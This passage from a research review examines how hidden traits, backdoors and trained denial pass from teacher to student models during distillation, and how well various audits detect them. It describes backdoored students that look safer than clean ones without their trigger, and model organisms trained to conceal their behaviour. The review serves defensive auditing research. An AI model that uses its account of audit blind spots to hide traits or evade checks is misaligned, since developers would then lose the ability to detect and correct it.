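which cancels out a general tendency to agree. The teacher and student were copies of Gemma-3-1B. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities on prompts that contained users' claims, with words of agreement and correction left out of the loss. It still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Leaving out the neighbours of those words as well only reduced this to 59%, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the preference for a single word.

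To find out which part of the model carried the behaviour, Madl combined parts of the student with parts of the original model. The student's internal layers kept the sycophancy when joined to the original output layer. The student's output layer had almost no effect when joined to the original internal layers. Madl concludes that the route a trait takes, and not the model as a whole, decides which audit can work:

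| Case | What carries the trait | Coverage, before training | Scan for unusual words, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | Internal weights | Predicts transfer | Does not apply |
| Favoured word or brand | Output vectors of related words | Unreliable | Finds the word |
| Sycophancy | Internal weights | Slightly positive, no usable threshold | Finds something odd, but not the behaviour |

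Madl reports that sycophancy evaded four audits in two model families, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first audit, coverage, was too weak to use. The second, a scan of the student, found unusual words, but editing them did not reduce the sycophancy. Madl ran the third, a search for inputs that bring out hidden behaviour, on a harmless stand-in for a backdoor rather than on sycophancy. The fourth, a general method for blocking transfer, acts on output vectors, so it was unlikely to stop sycophancy. It also ruined the model before it removed even a preference for a particular word.

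The backdoor result is worrying because this kind of probing could miss the backdoor. The student would approve restricted requests only when they contained a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the Gemma student with the backdoor was harder to push into compliance than clean students were, so probing could make it look safer than the clean ones. The Qwen student with the backdoor looked like a clean one.

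The sycophancy experiment is also not subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the training prompts contained the kind of claim that triggers the behaviour. The test used only about 20 facts. An ordinary sycophancy test would have found the problem in the student. These audits failed as a way to find behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

Madl released distill-lint, a tool that checks a student after training and needs neither the teacher nor any retraining. It compares the student with its base model and looks for words whose probability has risen more than it does in clean students. It then checks whether the output vectors are responsible and, if so, edits them. Its scan separated 60 students with a favoured word from clean ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999 and a false positive rate of 6.7%. A clean result is not evidence that a student lacks behaviours like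 sycophancy.

The scan might also flag many harmless words in a reasoning model. When Madl scanned an openly released chat model from the OLMo family, the most elevated words included "always", "usually" and "avoid", which is a normal result of chat training. A student trained on reasoning traces would presumably show a similar rise in the words its teacher uses to check its work.

The classification does not help much before training either, because Madl gives auditors no test to predict which route an unknown trait will take.

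### Activations and gradients

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether a model's activations, which interpretability researchers usually study, reveal a hidden preference in a dataset. They gave the original model 512 number lists from a teacher steered towards an animal and 512 ordinary lists, then compared the average activations for the two sets. The difference was unrelated to the teacher's steering vector. Adding the difference to the model did not produce a preference for the animal, and the words most closely associated with the difference were meaningless.

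Gradients did somewhat better. They show how training on the lists would change the activations, so they depend on how the lists differ from the model's predictions as well as on what the lists contain. In Gemma 2B, the average gradient for each dataset aligned best with the vector for the teacher's preferred animal, and adding the gradient to the model moderately increased the preference for that animal. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the gradient had no significant effect. Gradients did not reveal the preference in either model when the teacher got it from an instruction.

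The success with steered teachers fits the one-step algebra, in which the first step is a distorted version of the teacher's change. The distortion also limits the method's use. Hadley and Gultepe recognised the right animal by comparing the signal with a set of animal vectors, and they say they would probably have missed it otherwise. An auditor could prepare vectors for a list of feared traits, but would learn little about a trait not on the list.

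SALVE works best when the teacher had an instruction, while gradients worked only when it had a steering vector. Running both would cover more cases, but most teachers that a developer worries about have neither. Their traits come from training, and neither study tested a teacher that had undergone ordinary full fine-tuning. *From Data to Behavior* proposes another method, MDF, which amplifies signals in a model's internal representations to predict behaviour before training. MDF differs from reading average activations, so the negative result for activations does not rule it out.

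### Giving the job to an AI agent

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools and decides what to investigate. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read lines of the dataset and get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model. It could also run code, question the original and fine-tuned models, and test either one on harmful requests. At the end, it gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

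The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks and five harmless datasets. For most of the attacks, a content filter flagged no examples. The table shows how often the agent caught the attacks at two false positive rates.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, both models and summaries | 43.7% | 51.1% |
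| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Only the first row is an audit before training, because all the others use the fine-tuned model. The headline figure of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless datasets, a 1% false positive rate. With no false alarms allowed, the agent with all tools caught only 6.2% of the attacks. Combining ten audits into one verdict was steadier, catching 49.4% of attacks without any false alarms when given access to the dataset and both models.

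The agent did well when the data contained a clue it could follow up. It learned a substitution cipher from a few examples, asked the fine-tuned model a harmful question in that cipher, and decoded the answer. The summaries helped it find a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were malicious.

The agent caught number lists from a misaligned teacher less often than any other attack. The lists contained nothing for it to follow up, and when it did flag them, it was often for the wrong reason. It suspected that the repeated request to give only numbers was a way around the model's safeguards. It then tried the same wording with harmful requests and sometimes got harmful answers.

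A newer model than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably do better on the ciphers, but it may not do much better on number lists, where the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a broader test for such auditors. A model reads a whole dataset, which may or may not have a hidden effect, and predicts what would surprise a developer after training. A grader can then compare the prediction with the trained model's answers. An auditor would get credit for finding any unexpected trait, whereas Egler and colleagues asked only about harm.

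An audit using only the dataset and both models cost about $1, while fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so a developer could afford to run many audits.

### Would any of this work on long reasoning traces?

None of the studies of SALVE, coverage, gradients or Egler and colleagues' agent included long reasoning traces. SALVE's main tests used number lists and answers cut to 20 tokens, and Hadley and Gultepe used only number lists. Madl mostly used random noise or short prompts. Egler and colleagues tested their agent on eight attacks, including ciphers, insecure code and number lists, but none used worked solutions like those in public reasoning datasets.

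The datasets that Chaudhari and colleagues tampered with would make a good test, and a hard one for SALVE. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each, and ten of the traces contain a 200-token digression advertising a product. The digressions make up 0.04% of the text, so even if a prompt about the product reduced the loss by 1 on each of their tokens, the average loss would fall by only 0.0004. In the number-list experiments, the true prompt reduced it by 0.113, nearly 300 times as much. SALVE would almost certainly describe the style of the solutions and miss the advertisement.

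An agent that summarised the whole dataset might do better than the graders Chaudhari and colleagues tried, which scored each trace separately. The product's name is in plain text, so the agent could notice that ten chemistry solutions mention the same VPN, which is suspicious even if each mention seems innocent.

By contrast, a trait that runs through all of a teacher's traces leaves plenty of evidence, but that evidence is mixed with everything else that distinguishes the teacher's writing, including length, layout and self-checking. A single recovered prompt would probably describe those features first. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing a dataset into parts and finding a prompt for each, which could allow the prompts to cover less obvious traits. An auditor could also run SALVE on two teachers' answers to the same questions and compare the recovered prompts. As in Google DeepMind's experiments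 with swapped responses, this would require a second teacher that does not share the trait.

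## What can an audit of the trained student reveal?

After training, an auditor can observe the student's behaviour instead of predicting it from the data, and can compare its weights with those of its base model. Simple questions often expose a trait that shows up in everyday answers, but they can fail when the student denies the trait or shows it only after a trigger.

### Asking the student

Draganov and colleagues audited two groups of students from their Phantom Transfer experiments, in which filtering the data had not stopped a hidden preference from passing to the students. One group gave answers that favoured Ronald Reagan. The other gave answers that favoured Catholicism, but mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

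The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one language model interviews the student over several turns and another grades the conversation. They also wrote the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the student finish it. Finally, they asked the student four direct questions, including what its favourite thing was. For the last two audits, GPT-5 read the answers and judged whether anything was unusual.

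Petri hardly distinguished the Reagan students from a clean Gemma model. On a scale of 0 to 10 for how much attention a model's behaviour needs, the students scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4. When the researchers told the interviewer to look for favouritism, the students scored 4.0 to 6.4 and the clean model 4.5. Direct questions worked much better, as the share of audits with each result shows:

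| Result of direct questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Clean Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan students: something is off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Reagan students: favouritism identified | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Students with a trigger: something is off | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Students with a trigger: backdoor identified | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

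GPT-5 found every Reagan student suspicious but often could not identify the reason. It never identified the favouritism in the OLMo student. The only control was a Gemma model, so some of the suspicion about the other three students may reflect ordinary differences between models. With prefilled answers, which the researchers could test only on the open models, GPT-5 flagged 60% of audits for the Gemma student and 100% for the OLMo student, but also 40% for the clean model.

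None of the direct questions mentioned Reagan, so they were unlikely to elicit the preference from students with the trigger. GPT-5 flagged the Gemma student in 80% of audits, but its explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

### Testing the model that people will use

An audit can also miss a trait because the test differs from the training data or from the product. Earlier experiments found that the system prompt can have this effect, and the answer format can too. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed animal preferences to students through two sets of reasoning traces, one on school maths problems and one on everyday knowledge. The students rarely named the animal when asked for a one-word answer. They named it more often when asked to reason first, in the format of the training data. An auditor who tests a reasoning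 student with short questions and answers could miss a trait that appears when the student reasons.

The numerical precision of the weights matters too. Developers often compress a model before release through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained two Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from a teacher that loved pandas, and two controls on lists from a neutral teacher. They then compressed all four models and measured the probability of answering "panda" when asked for a favourite animal. They defined the strength of the preference as

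R = (student − control) / (student − control at 16 bits)

so a value of 1 means that compression left it unchanged.

| Version | Controls, average | Two panda students | Strength R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1, 1 |
| 8 bits, HQQ method | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4 bits, HQQ method | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| 4 bits, NF4 method | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

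At 4 bits, one common quantization method strengthened the preference and the other removed most of it, although their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. The different outcomes came from how the errors were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled the HQQ errors within groups of 64 weights, without changing the size of any error, R ranged from 0.22 to 1.58.

They also trained students on text that openly mentioned pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the first pair. R for these students stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 across the same compression methods. Subliminal preferences may therefore be unusually fragile, but the students trained on open mentions needed only 9 training steps instead of 342, and their weights changed by a different amount. These differences could also explain their stability.

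Both 4-bit compression methods preserved over 99% of the student's original weight change. An audit that measured only this change would have given nearly the same result for two models, even though one's preference was four times as strong as the other's. The study covers one model, one harmless preference and two training runs, so it can't show how often this happens. But testing the compressed version that users will receive takes little effort.

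### Distilling a suspect to expose it

A model that has learned to hide a trait may pass all of these tests. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* proposes using the suspect model as a teacher and questioning its student instead. If the student learns the trait faster than it learns to hide it, the student's answers provide indirect evidence about the teacher. The paper also tests ways to distil a suspect model's skills without its traits.

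The researchers used 14 model organisms from AuditBench, a collection built for testing audits. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B with a hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained further to deny it. These models served as teachers and answered everyday prompts from the Alpaca dataset. The students started as copies of the original Llama and were trained to match the probabilities their teacher assigned to its 20 most likely tokens at each position.

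The researchers asked every model 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants, and sampled four answers to each. A grading model that knew the hidden behaviour counted an answer as a confession if it described the behaviour. The averages depended heavily on the system prompt:

| System prompt | Teachers | Students, at their peak | Teachers, best of 35 simulated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
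| Gives the model a name | 4.4% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 6.9% | 40.2% | 9.5% |
| Demands that the model state its goal and never deny having one | 21.8% | 64.7% | 26.3% |

The students' figures are peak rates across 35 checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. This favours the students, since the highest of 35 noisy measurements tends to be too high. To estimate the advantage, the researchers resampled each teacher's answers to simulate 35 tests and took the highest rate. The last column shows that this advantage explains only a small part of the gap.

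For some behaviours, the student's confessions rose sharply and then fell as training continued. The researchers think the student first learned about the behaviour and later learned to hide it. The fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never learned to deny their behaviour, which supports this explanation. An auditor who tested only the finished student could miss an earlier version that confessed more often.

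A real auditor would not know what to look for, so the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few randomly chosen answers and asked it to describe any hidden behaviour, without a list of possibilities. Under the most demanding system prompt, it identified at least the topic from three answers in 78% of attempts when the answers came from students, and in 38% when they came from teachers. With 20 answers, the figures were 87% and 80%. This test also used each student's best checkpoint, which the researchers had picked knowing the hidden behaviour.

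Auditing students revealed the topic of the hidden behaviour more reliably than its details. With 50 answers, the auditor described the exact behaviour in 49% of attempts with students and 62% with teachers. For example, one teacher withheld information from users who might harm animals. The auditor usually recognised its student's concern for animal welfare but missed the withholding. Auditing the student may therefore be most useful for finding a topic on which to test the teacher more thoroughly.

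### Confessions from innocent models

Telling a model in its system prompt that it has a special goal could make any model invent one. To check this, the researchers distilled an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B model and graded its student's answers against all 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, the answers matched at most 1.5% of the time at any checkpoint. For the other two, self-promotion and a wish for users to become emotionally attached, they matched up to 16.5% of the time, compared with 97% and 100% for students whose teachers had those behaviours. The original Llama already gave some matching answers before distillation, so most of these false positives came from the system prompt.

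The blind auditor had more trouble with models that had no hidden behaviour. Even with 50 answers, it correctly concluded that the ordinary model's student had none in only 18% of attempts. It usually described a vague goal instead, such as maximising user engagement. A developer who tried this audit on a harmless teacher would therefore usually get a false report of a hidden goal, and would have to decide whether it was specific enough to take seriously.

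Another possible problem is that the students learned about the behaviours from visible examples in their training data. A grading model found such examples in about 0.01% to over 80% of the answers, depending on the teacher. The researchers trained students on the teachers' text with and without these examples, and the confession rates did not differ significantly. They avoided token probabilities in this test because probabilities can reveal a behaviour that the text does not.

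One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on, a habit that can't be seen in a single answer. Its students still described it in more than 80% of their answers under the most demanding prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. Much of the transfer therefore seems to be subliminal. If so, the method might also work on a model that misbehaves too rarely to leave many examples in its output.

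### When distillation does not expose the teacher

The method depends on a close match between teacher and student. Llama-3.1-8B students trained on the same data confessed in 18% of answers under the most demanding prompt, less often than the teachers did. Llama-3.1-70B students, which shared the teachers' pretraining but not their later training, confessed in 63%.

The researchers originally hoped to distil a powerful suspect model into a weaker, unrelated model that they trusted. They now suggest distilling the suspect model into an earlier version of itself, from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders rarely have access to such a version, and the earlier version of a very capable model may already be able to evade audits.

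Results were also weak for teachers that had learned to deny their behaviour through KTO, a method that trains on answers labelled as desirable or undesirable. Under the same prompt, these teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers, and their students peaked at 7% on average. The researchers think KTO is more likely to have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving the students less to learn, than to have made the teachers better at hiding it. Their evidence comes from a tool that translates a model's activations into words. Its output identified the hidden behaviour 32% to 41% of the time for the original teachers, but only 5% to 6% of the time for the KTO versions.

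This tool's results for the original teachers also correlated with how often their students confessed (0.60 to 0.89, depending on the system prompt). Reading the teacher's activations might therefore work as well as distilling it, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main result shows that trained denial can transfer more slowly than the behaviour it hides. It does not show this for models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, or for reasoning models, because the teachers included neither.

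### Reading a trait from the weights

An auditor with the student's weights does not have to rely on its answers. The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* looks for words that the student's LoRA changes favour. For each word w, it takes the base model's internal representation of the word, subtracts the average for the other candidates, and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction τ, and the word's score is

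s(w) = Σ |τ′ΔW|²

where ΔW is the change to one weight matrix and τ′ is the transpose of τ. The sum covers the matrices that write to the activations passed from layer to layer. A high score means that the change can push those activations strongly along the word's direction.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with "cat" pointing along the first and "tray" along the second. If training added (3, 4) to a matrix's first row and (0, 1) to its second, "cat" scores 3² + 4² = 25 and "tray" scores 0² + 1² = 1.

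The researchers tested the lens on 30 students that had trained on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal or colour. It ranked the right word first among 12,688 English words for 24 students, and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, it ranked a closely related word first, such as "kitten" for students that liked cats and "turquoise" for one that liked teal. When the choice was limited to 30 animals or 30 colours, the lens put the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the same options by how much the students' own answers had changed put the right one first for at most 17.

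Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no hidden preference, so the researchers compared each word's score with its usual range in ten neutral students. This comparison separated 54 students with a preference from the neutral ones without error.

The lens worked less well with teachers that hated something. The top words for their students were negative, such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated animal or colour was not in the top ten for any of 19 students. When the researchers added phrases such as "hate owl" to the candidates, the right phrase came first for 11 students, but an auditor would have to think of the phrase beforehand.

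Like Madl's distill-lint, the weight lens is best suited to traits that a word can name. It was tested on students that had learned little except how to continue number lists, so it might flag harmless words in a student trained on reasoning traces.

### What several students have in common

Egan and colleagues try to separate the trait from everything else a student learns. In their method, STIFLE, one teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and each dataset trains a fresh copy of the same base model. The skills learned vary with the task, but the teacher's trait should change each student's weights similarly. STIFLE therefore looks for the part of the weight changes that is most consistent across students, even if it is small.

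For example, suppose that only two directions in the weights matter, one for the trait and one for skill, and that four datasets produce these changes:

| Dataset | Trait part | Skill part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 0.75 |

The mean change, (1, 3), points mostly at skill. Dividing each part by its variance gives (100, 0.75), which is almost pure trait.

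A real auditor does not know which direction is which, so STIFLE works with whole weight changes. If m is their mean and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances, the estimated trait direction is

u = S⁻¹m / |S⁻¹m|

In the example, the trait and skill parts do not vary together, so this is the same as dividing each mean by its variance.

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions:

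- The trait appears in every weight change with the same sign, and varies much less for its size than any shared skill does.
- The trait is not stronger in the datasets that demand more of a skill.
- Changes needed for only one task are unrelated to each other and cancel out in the average.

They measure inconsistency as the variance divided by the squared mean, which is 0.01 for the trait in the example and about 0.44 for the skill. When the skill part is at least as large as the trait part, the share of u's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

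(trait inconsistency / skill inconsistency)²

plus a small error if the assumptions hold only approximately. In the example, this limit is about 0.0005 and the actual share is about 0.00006.

### Finding and removing the shared change

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks. The tasks included number lists, lists of names or minerals, code, news summaries and the two sets of reasoning traces. To test a student from one task, the researchers calculated the trait direction from the other nine, so the result could not depend on anything peculiar to that task. They then edited the student's weight change, Δ, to

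Δ − α(Δ · u)u

At α = 1, this removes the change's entire component along u. For every task with a measure of performance, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference without harming performance. Choosing that value requires a test for the trait, so the auditor first has to identify the trait.

To do that, the researchers raised α well above 1, which reverses and strengthens the direction. The students began to name the animal as their favourite again, even though the direction was reversed. When α was between about 5 and 8, they also mentioned the animal when asked for their least favourite animal or for unrelated facts, such as the capital of France. Performance on the original task had collapsed by then, but an auditor could still see which animal kept appearing.

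The direction may represent the animal as a topic more than a liking for it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers when their teachers hated cats, compared with 42% when their teachers loved cats. This did not happen with owls or the colour crimson, so students sometimes pick up the teacher's attitude too.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues recommend treating the direction as a lead and amplifying it to see what changes. They do not report what the method finds when the teacher has no trait, so it is hard to judge how often false alarms occur. Reasoning datasets could cause many false alarms. A teacher that restates problems and checks answers will do so in mathematics, science and programming, so these habits would also look like a consistent trait.

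STIFLE will also miss a trait that is strong in only some of the datasets. Egan and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless, because a student would not reliably acquire such a trait. Chaudhari and colleagues' tampered traces are evidence against this, since advertisements placed only in chemistry solutions affected answers about online privacy. If an auditor divided that dataset by subject, only the chemistry part would contain the advertisements, and STIFLE would probably treat their effect as part of learning chemistry.

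Both studies demonstrate their weight-based methods only on students trained with LoRA. Transfer is usually weaker under full fine-tuning, so a fully fine-tuned student could contain a fainter trait among much larger weight changes. An auditor could still calculate the difference in weights, but neither study shows whether the trait would stand out.

### Why dormant triggers remain hard

If one ordinary prompt in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, an auditor who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. The auditor would then have to notice a single strange answer among 10,000.

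An auditor who has the training data can search it for possible triggers. This would find a fixed string attached to many prompts, but it would not work for the Phantom Transfer students, because filters had removed open references to Reagan from their training prompts. The name still activated the preference after training. Draganov and colleagues also told Petri's interviewer to look for backdoors and other conditional behaviour. The students scored between 2.3 and 5.2 out of 10 for signs of a backdoor, and the clean model scored 4.8.

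Distilling the suspect model is unlikely to help expose a backdoor. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tested this with a copy of a known backdoor, which did not reach the student. A teacher may also have no knowledge of its backdoor, in which case its student could not disclose it. De Muri and colleagues found that some triggers made of common words do pass through token probabilities, but the student's backdoor would then be just as hard to find as the teacher's.

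Methods that examine the weights have an advantage because a backdoor is present there even when no prompt activates it. The weight lens needs no test prompts for the student, so in principle it could find a backdoor without the trigger. However, its tests covered only simple preferences, and Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to later work.

Madl's audits missed conditional behaviour carried by a student's internal layers. Madl recommends controlling which teachers and data enter training instead of relying on a check of the finished model.

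## Can training be changed to leave the trait behind?

Changing the training can keep a student from picking up a simple preference. In one experiment, using fewer examples and repeating each one more often cut a hidden animal preference from 34% to 2%, while the student kept its gains in mathematics. There is much less evidence that such changes work for more dangerous traits, and several other methods work only if the developer already knows which trait to block.

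### Fewer examples, more repetition

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* uses the animal-loving Qwen teacher and the Llama student from the paraphrasing experiments described earlier. Qwen was better at maths than Llama. Llama trained on 16,000 of Qwen's filtered answers to everyday prompts and olympiad problems. Before training, Llama solved 40% of a separate set of olympiad problems and named the animal about 1% of the time. Afterwards it solved 77% and named the animal 34% of the time. About 15% of the gain in maths came from learning the required answer format.

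The researchers plotted accuracy against preference throughout training to find methods that ended with high accuracy and a weak preference. Repeating a smaller set of examples worked best. The researchers kept the total at 16,000 presentations and varied the set from 8,000 examples shown twice to 1,000 shown 16 times. With 1,000 examples, the student named the animal 2% of the time and kept its gain in maths. Accuracy was highest with 4,000 examples shown four times.

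They suggest that a student that sees the same text repeatedly memorises its wording instead of learning the weak signal spread across it. The earlier arithmetic on weak leanings gives a similar answer. Suppose each example leans towards the trait by 0.01 on average, with random variation of about 1. Over 16,000 different examples, the leanings total 160 and the random variation about 126. Over 1,000 examples shown 16 times, the leanings still total 160, but the random variation grows to about 506 because the same variations repeat. The skill is easier than the trait to learn from a small set because every solution demonstrates it openly. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to improve their student's maths.

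The same reasoning suggests that repeated training on the same data won't help against content that anyone can read. When Chaudhari and colleagues inserted advertisements into ten of 1,000 traces, extra passes through the data increased the attack's success rate until it levelled off.

The other changes that needed no knowledge of the trait were less effective. As described earlier, paraphrasing either left much of the preference in place or reduced maths accuracy. The researchers also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of Qwen's answers with Llama's own, written without the instruction. Preference and maths accuracy fell together, so the trade-off was no better than with ordinary distillation.

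### Inoculation prompting

The other method that worked well was inoculation prompting, in which the developer uses the system prompt to request the unwanted trait during training, then removes that prompt before anyone uses the model. The student can learn to show the trait in response to the prompt rather than by default.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with school maths solutions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits and also used them in everyday conversation. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model learned only the Spanish.

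The researchers think the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose the student gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1% without the prompt and 90% with it. The prompt reduces the word's loss from 4.6 to 0.1. Training raises a word's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, and this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The prompt does not make the capitals more likely, so the student still has to learn them.

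A prompt that does not make the trait more likely leaves the push unchanged, which is why the developer has to know the trait. In the Qwen and Llama experiment, the researchers tried six training prompts:

- the ordinary assistant prompt
- meaningless text
- a statement that the model loves animals
- a statement that it loves a fictional character of the right species
- the animal's name repeated three times
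- a statement that it loves the animal

More specific prompts led to a weaker final preference, and none of the prompts changed the gain in maths much. The test was favourable because the most specific prompt nearly paraphrased the teacher's instruction. That wouldn't be possible with a teacher that acquired its trait in training, because there would be no such instruction to paraphrase.

For some traits, an inoculation prompt can work with only a loose description. Tan and colleagues found that one prompt describing a malicious assistant greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three narrow datasets, including one that contained only odd tastes in art and music. They also inoculated against a backdoor with a prompt that described the model only as behaving unusually when its input contains an unusual token. A developer could write such a prompt without knowing the trigger or the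 behaviour, but prompts with no reference to a trigger had little effect. Half of the 12,000 training examples contained this trigger, so the result may not hold for a dataset with only a few altered traces.

Some models inoculated against broad misalignment still became misaligned when a later system prompt said they write insecure code, although that prompt had not appeared in training. An audit should therefore include prompts likely to elicit the trait.

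### Is an owl a good stand-in for misalignment?

An animal preference is easy to measure, but measuring it may teach us little about a trait such as deceptiveness. The test asks for a favourite animal in one word, so a student could pass by answering "owl" without learning to like owls. For example, students of cat-hating teachers sometimes named cats as animals they loved.

More complicated traits may also be passed on in a different way. The animal preference passed easily from Qwen to Llama, whereas the hidden behaviours from AuditBench transferred much more weakly when the student had a different base model. The researchers considered using broadly misaligned teachers, but the ones they trained had lost too much mathematical ability to teach mathematics.

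Another weakness is that the skill came largely from the olympiad solutions and the preference from the everyday answers, so a developer with this dataset could have left out the everyday answers. The researchers expect their results to hold when the same text carries both the skill and the preference, but they have not tested that. A capable misaligned teacher might also choose what to hide in its output, unlike the teacher here, which was following an instruction about owls.

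### Changing the loss, the model or the data

The table compares five other methods. Egan and colleagues point out that masking divergence tokens and removing a steering vector have the same main limitation as inoculation, because both require knowing what the trait is.

| Method | What the developer must know | Cost in skill | Tested on reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss | The trait | Unclear | Main evidence is from number lists |
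| Removing the trait's steering vector | The trait | Unclear | No |
| Limiting drift along a trait direction | The trait | 0 to 4 points on number lists | No |
| Penalising early drift from the base model | Nothing about the trait | 0.8 points on average | Yes, school maths |
| Consensus across datasets | The source of each example | Small on simple tasks | No |

To find divergence tokens, a developer needs versions of the teacher with and without the trait. Gisler and colleagues note that researchers have not tested whether these tokens explain transfer through paraphrases. Masking these tokens in a reasoning trace could also remove useful lessons, because a token where the two teachers differ might be the start of a better method.

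*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that removing the steering vector worked better in the teacher than in the trained student. The student's vector is its average change in activations, so a developer could calculate it without identifying the trait. But a student trained on number lists learns little besides the trait, whereas the average change after training on reasoning traces would also include the new skill.

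*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* limits the shift during training instead. The researchers use a fixed set of test answers to measure how far the student has moved towards a known trait. If c is that movement, they add a penalty to the loss,

λ[max(0, c − h)² + max(0, l − c)²]

where l and h are the limits of normal variation and λ sets the strength. The student trains as usual while c stays between the limits. In Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number lists. Llama-3.1-8B lost about four points of accuracy in the animal experiments. Continuing a number list is a much easier skill to preserve than olympiad maths.

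### Holding the student back early

Yanagisawa and colleagues developed a method that needs no description of the trait and tested it on maths traces. Their liminal training penalises the student for moving away from its base model, mostly at the start:

loss = SFT loss + λ(t) · D(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution, p is the student's, and D is the KL divergence between them at each token. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

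Across five models trained on school maths traces, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.3 points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. The gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, though Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points. Gemma 3 4B, which accounted for most of the original effect, was still 4.1 points more likely to name the animal after liminal training. Stopping training early did not prevent the transfer. Freezing the model's early layers reduced it only partly, and maths accuracy fell further as the researchers froze more of them.

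Another experiment shows why the timing matters. The researchers trained a small Qwen student on maths solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French, then asked the student questions in English. The French figures are averages over training, and the 5.5% before training includes mistakes by the language detector.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
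| Before any training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |

A constant penalty blocked the French but also much of the maths. This may help explain why, in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, an ordinary KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it reduced malicious answers as much as the paper's own method did.

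Liminal training is the most practical of these methods for an unknown trait, but the evidence for it comes from small models and at most 1,024 short traces per student. Misalignment did not transfer reliably in the experiments, so they could not show whether the penalty stops it. Long reasoning traces may also require the student to move further from the base model than school maths does, and the penalty could then reduce its skill more.

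### Keeping what several datasets agree on

A developer with several datasets for the same task could keep only what they have in common. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The copies then generate new answers together, one token at a time, and a fresh student trains on those answers. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any copy gives it, and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

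Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 5%. Training one copy on one dataset raises this to 45%, while training another copy on a different dataset leaves it at 5%. Averaging the two copies' probabilities would give 25%, but taking the minimum gives 5% before rescaling. A stricter version starts from the base model's probability and changes it only when every copy's probability moves in the same direction, by the smallest of their changes.

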